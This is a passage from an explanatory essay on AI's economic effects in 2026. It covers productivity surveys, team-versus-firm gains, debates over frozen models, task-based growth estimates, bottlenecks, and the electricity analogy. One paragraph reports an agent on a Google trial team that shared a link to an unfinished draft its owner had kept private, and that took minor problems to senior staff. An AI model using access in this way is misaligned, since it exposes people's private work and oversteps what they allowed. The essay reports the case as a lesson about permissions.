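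*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Among users, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That 37% was about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations scaling up AI had risen from 38% to 44%.

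The 37% figure counts any contribution to profit, so it would not rise if the same firms gained more. But the share of "high performers", firms that credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant, also stayed flat, at about 6%. Profit can also understate the benefits of AI, because when all the firms in an industry cut their costs, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. A delay before profits rise would also be normal, as it was with electrification.

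The personal gains may be smaller than people think. The developers in METR's first trial badly overestimated theirs, and McKinsey's respondents have also overestimated AI's effects. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had.

Scientists report saving more time with AI than the average user does. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI helps less with laboratory work, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, so a scientist who produces ideas faster may wait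 longer to test them.

### Fast teams inside slow companies

In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives at firms that have adopted AI aggressively repeatedly tell him that a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive than they were a year ago. These teams finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months, but the executives see no comparable gain across the company. Instead, the teams cause infighting by doing work that used to belong to legal, marketing or engineering.

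These are second-hand accounts from unnamed companies, without measurements. The Bun port showed that such speeds are possible, at least on suitable work. The small size of the teams also explains part of the contrast between team and company. If three people in a company of 10,000 become 100 times as productive, they do the work of 300, which adds only about 3% to the company's output even if nothing slows them down.

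Mollick mainly blames tools built for one person. Today's products let one person work with one AI or direct many agents. A company that gives AI to 10,000 people therefore has 10,000 private accounts, and what one person learns doesn't reach the others. Developers have begun to sell shared agents, such as Claude Tag, which a team can assign work to in Slack. Mollick's team found that Claude followed instructions from everyone, and that nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a colleague or a coordinator.

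Mollick reports that Google researchers put an agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. It got a lot of work done, but when someone casually asked about a poster, it posted a link to an unfinished draft that the owner had not wanted anyone to see. It also took minor problems to senior people. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Learning to work together with AI*, connects such mistakes to what psychologists call transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. Few companies have written that knowledge down for an agent to read.

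The poster also shows why permissions are difficult. The agent had the same access as a colleague but lacked a colleague's sense of when to use it. If a firm restricts access, the agent can't do much of the work, but if the firm allows full access, someone has to watch for mistakes of this kind.

Scattered information causes problems even when an agent has permission to read it. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Beyond Copy and Paste* (2026), based on 20 interviews at game studios, describes a small studio where a customer's bug report automatically becomes a ticket and a coding agent has a fix ready for review within minutes. A programmer at a larger studio replied that a colleague there still copied reports from one system to another by hand. The paper says the most dramatic results came from studios built around AI from the start, which kept their designs and procedures in plain text files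 that a model could read.

In older firms, it may be unclear who can change a process. *AI productivity starts with redesigning the work* (DeMent, 2026) gives the example of a customer's order, which sales takes, supply chain fulfils and finance bills. Many companies appoint someone to oversee the whole process but don't give that person authority over the departments. An agent might be able to handle the entire order, but nobody has the authority to allow it.

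Even a team with the right tools and permissions is limited by how fast its work can be reviewed. If a team's output rises from 5 projects a month to 50 but the legal department can check only 10, the backlog grows by 40 projects every month. Bun had a similar review backlog after its port.

### Unreliable systems or unprepared firms

Firms may also hold back because the systems make too many mistakes. If training stopped, a company could still organize its data and decide who is responsible for what, but it could reduce the model's errors only as far as a better harness allows. The claim that large gains would come even without further training therefore depends partly on why firms are holding back.

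Much of the evidence is consistent with the view that unreliability limits how deeply people use AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent failed more than four in five freelance projects, so a design firm that refuses to hand over whole projects is being sensible. OpenAI says that agents spread first in software partly because tests make the results easier to verify, whereas many office tasks lack clear criteria for a good result. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output.

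Models' unreliability also causes some of the organisational obstacles. Companies review an agent's work because it may be wrong, and they restrict its permissions because the agent may misuse them. A more reliable model would shorten review queues and make managers more willing to grant access. Companies would still have to decide which department is responsible for a customer's order and write down what only experienced employees know.

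People who have never tried the reasoning feature can't have found it unreliable in use. Firms in the same industry can buy the same models, yet in manufacturing, frontier firms generated 5.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, and in information and technology they generated 11.7 times as many. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports larger gains where AI fits well into existing systems and managers actively support its use.

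In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the 92 high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This doesn't show that redesign causes the gains, because a firm whose work suits AI has more reason to redesign it. McKinsey also sells advice on such changes. About 20% of respondents said operating costs limited their use of AI. High performers reported such limits on coding agents about three times as often as others.

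If unreliability were the main obstacle, each better model should raise use at typical firms even when those firms change nothing. Tokens per active user at these firms did grow over the past year, by 1.9 to 2.8 times depending on the industry, but the gap between them and frontier firms still widened, so something about the firms or their work must also matter. Frontier firms may be better organised, or they may have more programming and other work that a program can check.

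Growth outside programming may help show whether unreliability is what keeps some firms from using agents heavily. Between February and the August report, weekly Codex users in enterprise legal work rose 108-fold, compared with 5-fold in engineering, though OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers. Lawyers can't run automated tests on a contract the way programmers can on code. If lawyers are still using agents heavily in a year, unreliability will be a less convincing explanation for the firms that aren't.

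## Whether fully integrated current models would transform the economy

If every AI lab stopped training models today, firms could still spend the next ten years building better harnesses for existing models, connecting agents to their data and reorganising their work. As chips got cheaper, firms could also run more copies of the same models. People who have considered this scenario disagree about how much the economy would change, partly because they make different assumptions about what would stay the same.

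"Frozen models" means that nobody changes any model's weights again, while "frozen methods" means that laboratories invent no new algorithms but keep training with existing ones on whatever new data they can collect. An accountancy firm could have a model trained on its past tax returns under frozen methods, but not under frozen models.

### Who claims what

Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that two frozen models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". Mollick also says they can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed", but gives no figure for the effect on output.

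The evidence comes from personal projects. Astra turned Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D game. Fable reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, and placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots. Astra also made an animated trailer for Mollick's next book in 45 minutes, using 3D software that Mollick didn't know it could use.

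These projects show that even a close observer may not know what a model can do. They are weaker evidence about the economy, because a mistake such as putting a book on the wrong shelf does no harm. Mollick also chose the projects and knew enough about each to see where the model went wrong. Guiding a model this way can take a lot of work. Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, but Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long.

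On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that the "current suite of algorithms" was sufficient to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. His colleague Trenton Bricken expected this within five years, even if progress stalled and people had to teach the model every task separately. Both thought the cost of collecting the data would be trivial compared with the salaries at stake. Douglas imagined pretraining on recordings of office workers' screens, then rewarding the model for results such as a website that works and that people like. The two are often quoted to support the idea that a model already on sale could do most office work with better integration, but they were describing what existing methods could achieve with an enormous training programme.

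Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the conversation, disagreed the following month on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025). He thought that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away, and that more data would not change this estimate much. He thought large companies hold back because models cannot learn on the job, not because their managers are "stodgy". A person who edits a podcast for six months picks up hundreds of small preferences, while a model starts each session with the abilities it had on the first day. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong.

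Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. Ryan Greenblatt replied that some simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve those tasks, but that nobody had made an easy product for doing this. If so, Patel's examples are evidence of limits in current models that current training methods could overcome. Greenblatt still doubted that massive white-collar automation would come without further progress. He thought models failed at most useful work because they were poor agents or were confused, rather than because they couldn't learn on the job.

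Patel was judging models of the Claude 4 Opus generation, so the 25% limit may be too low for today's models. The saxophone comparison is also too strong for work that people can describe in writing, because short instructions from experts raised agents' pass rates considerably on SkillsBench. The comparison fits taste better, because experts often cannot put their taste into words.

### A job with no place for the model

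In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, written around the time of Claude 3.5 and o1-preview, Gwern attributes the models' limited usefulness more to the setup around them than to the models themselves. Gwern had written a short piece on why cats bite people who are petting them, valued it at about $100, and judged that the models' advice had contributed less than 5% of that. The models had all the relevant facts. With access to Gwern's notes, training on Gwern's style and permission to edit the website's files, they could probably have written the piece from a one-sentence idea. Gwern has perhaps ten such ideas a month, so that arrangement would have been worth about $1,000 a month, while Gwern was actually spending around $50.

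Companies have the same difficulty on a larger scale. While people were the only source of intelligence, any organisation that needed another kind would have failed, so the survivors have jobs suited to people and few valuable "AI-shaped holes". Gwern suggests that anyone who can't find a use for AI ask whether a capable human, working for free and only by email, could do the task. If not, the problem is something other than a lack of intelligence.

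The test does not cleanly separate the two explanations, because Gwern's imaginary helper also has amnesia. A real assistant who struggled in the first week would have learned the job and become useful by the sixth month, but a helper who forgets everything each night might never become useful, which is Patel's complaint about the models. A firm can partly make up for the missing memory by writing down more of what its staff know, but it has to do so only because the model cannot learn this by working there. Gwern's remedy also includes training on a personal archive, so some of the $1,000 a month is out of reach for frozen models.

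In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet. They therefore expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limit: new methods, products built on them, early adoption by individuals, and changes to organisations and laws. Freezing the models would halt only the first stage. On this account, a freeze would make little difference over the next ten years, but the other stages would take longer than that to complete.

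They add that access to a tool is a poor measure of its spread. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still held in July 2026 that the framework was correct barring a discontinuity such as AI systems that improve themselves. Frozen models cannot improve themselves, so their account should work best if models are frozen.

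### From tasks to output

None of these positions comes with a figure for output. Economists have a simple way to estimate one, which uses total factor productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital. By a result known as Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten, the gain from a new technology is roughly

share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

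Each task counts in proportion to its cost. If tasks that make up 10% of all costs become 20% cheaper, the economy saves 2% of its costs and can use the savings to produce about 2% more. *AI Economics* (2026), an online explainer, splits the formula into four factors. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to estimate the effect of AI over ten years, with roughly these inputs:

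- AI can help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
- Using it will be worth the cost on 23% of those.
- It saves 27% of the labour on each.
- Labour makes up about 55% of the cost.

Multiplying these four numbers (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55) gives about 0.7% more output from the same resources after a decade. In a 2024 draft, Acemoglu lowered the estimate to less than 0.55% because the studies behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. Tyler Cowen discussed the draft in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and found it plausible that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth. If that happened every year, the gain after a decade would be about ten times the 0.7% calculated above.

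The formula is more useful than these inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, and the 27% from experiments with early chatbots. Workers in the 2026 survey of generative AI already reported saving 2.2% of all working hours. With labour at 55% of costs, that is a 1.2% saving, nearly twice the 0.7% Acemoglu estimated for the decade. People may overestimate the time they save, as METR's developers did, and an hour saved isn't always an hour of extra output. Even so, his estimate now looks too low for ten years of integrating agents.

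A much bolder assumption is that AI halves the cost of half of all tasks. The gain would then be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which is about 2.3% a year compounded over ten years.

Halving the cost of a suitable task is plausible. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the expert 74% of the time on GDPval's office tasks. At that rate, using the model would cut total working time to about 54% of the original, if checking takes as long as it did for GPT-5 and the expert redoes the failures. The assumption that half of all tasks are suitable is harder to defend. Much of the world's work is cooking, building, nursing and driving, and the best agent in July failed most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, even though people had done all of them on a computer.

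### What would count as transformative

"Transformative AI" usually means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra defined it more precisely as software that would make the economy grow roughly ten times faster, from 2% or 3% a year to 20% or 30%, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. That condition is close to the full integration imagined here, so the threshold is a fair one to apply to current models.

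The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) gives two more modest benchmarks. The spread of broadband added about one percentage point to annual US growth in the late 1990s. Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme economic scenarios have growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. The table compares the estimates with broadband and with Cotra's threshold. Its figure for Patel's limit, a quarter of office work, is 12.5% of output, assuming that office work makes up half of all costs.

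| Case | Added growth, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.07 |
| Broadband in the late 1990s | About 1 |
| Patel's upper limit | 1.2 |
| Half of all tasks at half the cost | 2.3 |
| Cotra's threshold | 18 to 27 |

The bold case would raise annual growth from about 2% to a little over 4%, between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios. That would be a large gain, adding more than twice as much to growth as broadband did, and for longer. But it is still far below Cotra's threshold, and it would be temporary, whereas the industrial revolution transformed the world because growth continued for generations. Once firms had finished integrating a frozen model, growth would return to its ordinary rate, leaving the economy 25% larger than it would otherwise have been.

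Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "transformation" means. Mollick could be right that large sections of the economy would change beyond recognition, and a forecaster who requires 20% growth could also be right that no transformation had occurred. Patel rejects the claim that frozen models would be far more transformative than the internet, and on these assumptions even his upper limit is only slightly above the effect of broadband.

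### The tasks that do not speed up

Hulten's formula is accurate only for small changes, and the bold case involves a large one. The formula also assumes that people can move to wherever they are needed.

Suppose a firm has 50 people who write reports and 50 who check them, and produces 100 reports a week. AI halves the work of writing a report but leaves the work of checking it unchanged. The same 100 people could now produce 133 reports, a gain of 33% rather than the 25% given by the formula, but only if about 17 of the writers become checkers. If checking takes years of training and none of the writers can do it, the firm still produces 100 reports but needs only 25 writers. The economy then gains only if the other 25 find other useful work.

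The tasks that AI cannot do also limit the gain when everything else becomes free. If a product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does a share s of them at no cost, output can grow at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

If AI did half of all tasks for free, output would double, which is growth of 7.2% a year if spread over ten years. Growth of 20% a year would multiply output about sixfold over the same period, and would require AI to do 84% of all work for free. New investment in machinery could raise growth somewhat. But no benchmark result comes close to suggesting that current models could do 84% of all work, much of which is physical.

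AI may also tend to speed up tasks that aren't the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in many workflows, earlier software has already captured most of the available gains, while the bottlenecks persist because of regulation or other outside limits. In some fields the gains cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions for the same money, the court has more to read and the dispute takes just as long. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, also expects AI to create a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

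Human judgement may become one of these bottlenecks. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model a worker who improves a piece of work step by step. In each round the worker spots something worth improving with probability γ, and each improvement is worth M after costs. The process ends when the worker runs out of ideas. The expected total value is

V = γM / (1 − γ).

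A worker with γ of 0.5 produces a total of M, and a worker with γ of 0.9 produces 9M. If a tool doubles the value of every improvement, the first worker gains M and the second, who is better at seeing what needs doing, gains 9M. As tools improve, output therefore depends more on how many workers like the second there are. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may make full automation less likely, because someone has to specify an automated system's judgement in advance.

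This fits Mollick's projects, where a person chose the task and recognised a bad result. In the formula, however, γ is a fixed human trait, whereas Astra wrote the script and jokes for the trailer without being asked for either. If models can also supply some of the judgement, this bottleneck is less severe than the formula implies.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem measures the benefit of doing existing tasks more cheaply, but not the benefit of tasks that nobody did before because they cost too much, such as the port of Bun, or of products that don't exist yet. According to the Bennett School's article, almost all economic studies of AI have this gap, since they focus on how much AI will raise productivity and seldom cover what people will want from it. New products could add a great deal, but Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks that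 there are few so far and that most people have received no tangible new goods from AI.

Faster research could matter more, because it raises the growth rate instead of increasing output once. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important channels. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could make discoveries with large amounts of computing. If productivity growth started at 1.5% a year, doubling it would add 16% to output over ten years, about two-thirds as much as the bold case, and the extra growth might continue afterwards.

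The effect might also fade if the models never improve, because researchers would get a fixed amount of help while the remaining problems got harder and laboratory experiments stayed slow. The thought experiment also excludes AI systems doing AI research and building better successors, which many forecasters regard as the main route to growth of 20% or more.

### Forty years for electricity

American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity surged only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used the motors. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. This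 layout required new factories, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still worked.

Companies that give every employee a chatbot and change nothing else may be making the same mistake as the owners who kept their shafts. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this comparison, as do many people who are more optimistic about AI, because it explains why a powerful technology might show no results for years.

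Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues describe a related effect, the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm assigns 10 of its 100 employees to write down procedures, clean up data and train the rest. For a year it sells about 10% less with the same staff. Its measured productivity falls because statisticians count the wages but mostly not the valuable assets they paid for, such as the procedures and training. Later these assets raise sales, and measured productivity rises above its true level.

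US productivity figures could match such a dip. Frey cites a Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. On that measure, labour productivity grew 0.2% over the year, compared with roughly 3% a year during the computer boom around 2000. This cannot confirm the J-curve theory, because we would expect low productivity growth both at the start of a J-curve and if AI had little effect. Results from firms that finished reorganising some time ago would be a better test, and the share of high performers in McKinsey's survey has not grown.

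The delay may be shorter this time, partly because companies can install agents without rebuilding their premises. A single product change can alter how millions of people work. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT an automatic switch between models with GPT-5, the use of reasoning rose dramatically. The share of work done with AI is also growing quickly from a low base. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan put it at between 0.5% and 3.5% of US working hours, and the survey from May 2026 found 6.3%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but if they do, the share has grown by at least 80%.

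An agent can also do some of the work of its own integration, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The agent can move data between systems, write the code that connects them and draft procedures from old emails. Gwern expects reorganising workflows to be one of the first jobs people give models once they are capable enough. Current models do this kind of work well when tests can check the result, as in the large code rewrites, but badly when nothing can check it, as with the skills that agents wrote for themselves.

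The remaining work is slower, and agents do little to speed it up. A company has to decide who may approve a refund and who answers for a mistake, and a regulator has to accept the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone involved knows the drawbacks. OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that even willing firms find integration hard. Microsoft argues that identity checks, permissions and records of what each agent did allow AI to spread, though it sells the software for this. Mollick, by contrast, sees much of corporate caution as obstruction. When Microsoft wanted its own product teams to work differently, it took them off their normal duties for three weeks.

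Lee Vinsel, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), finds that people are adopting generative AI in a very ordinary way. Lambert thinks the whole revolution could take a century because society now resists change more than it did in earlier revolutions. Both may be right about daily life and hospitals but too pessimistic about software companies. Ten years is probably long enough to integrate the models at firms whose work is already in files and whose managers can change how it is done, but probably too short to integrate them into half of all tasks in the economy. The 25% gain is therefore better read as a generous upper estimate for frozen models than as a forecast.

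### Integration or the next model

The thought experiment differs from the real world in one way that favours integration. If training had stopped, nobody would gain by waiting.

Suppose a firm can spend $2 million rebuilding its claims department around today's agents and save $1 million a year. If a model that needs no such rebuilding arrives after 18 months, the firm has lost half a million dollars and would have done better to wait. The same project would keep saving money for as long as the department existed if models stopped improving. Rapid progress therefore slows integration, so today's adoption rate understates how quickly firms would adopt AI if progress stalled.

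*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) makes a similar point about the whole industry: unused capability has built up because models improve faster than anyone can absorb them, so slower progress would shrink it. Thompson notes that slower progress would also benefit the leading laboratories commercially, at a time when Anthropic's chief executive is calling on them to pace frontier development for the sake of safety.

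Some integration work stays useful when a better model arrives. Clean data, clear permissions, good tests and written procedures help with any model, and a more capable one may make better use of them. But a twelve-step workflow built to catch one model's typical mistakes soon becomes obsolete. Firms that can distinguish lasting work from short-lived work have less reason to delay integration until better models arrive.

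How much of the remaining integration work is worth doing depends on how soon models can learn a job by doing it. An agent with that ability would be close to Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, which needs little integration. In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave this an even chance by 2032, and in December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to the June essay with an even chance by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up the research. On Patel's dates, a firm that starts its two-year project now will probably recover the cost and earn several years of savings before the better model arrives, but on Kokotajlo's dates the firm may have only just finished the project by then.
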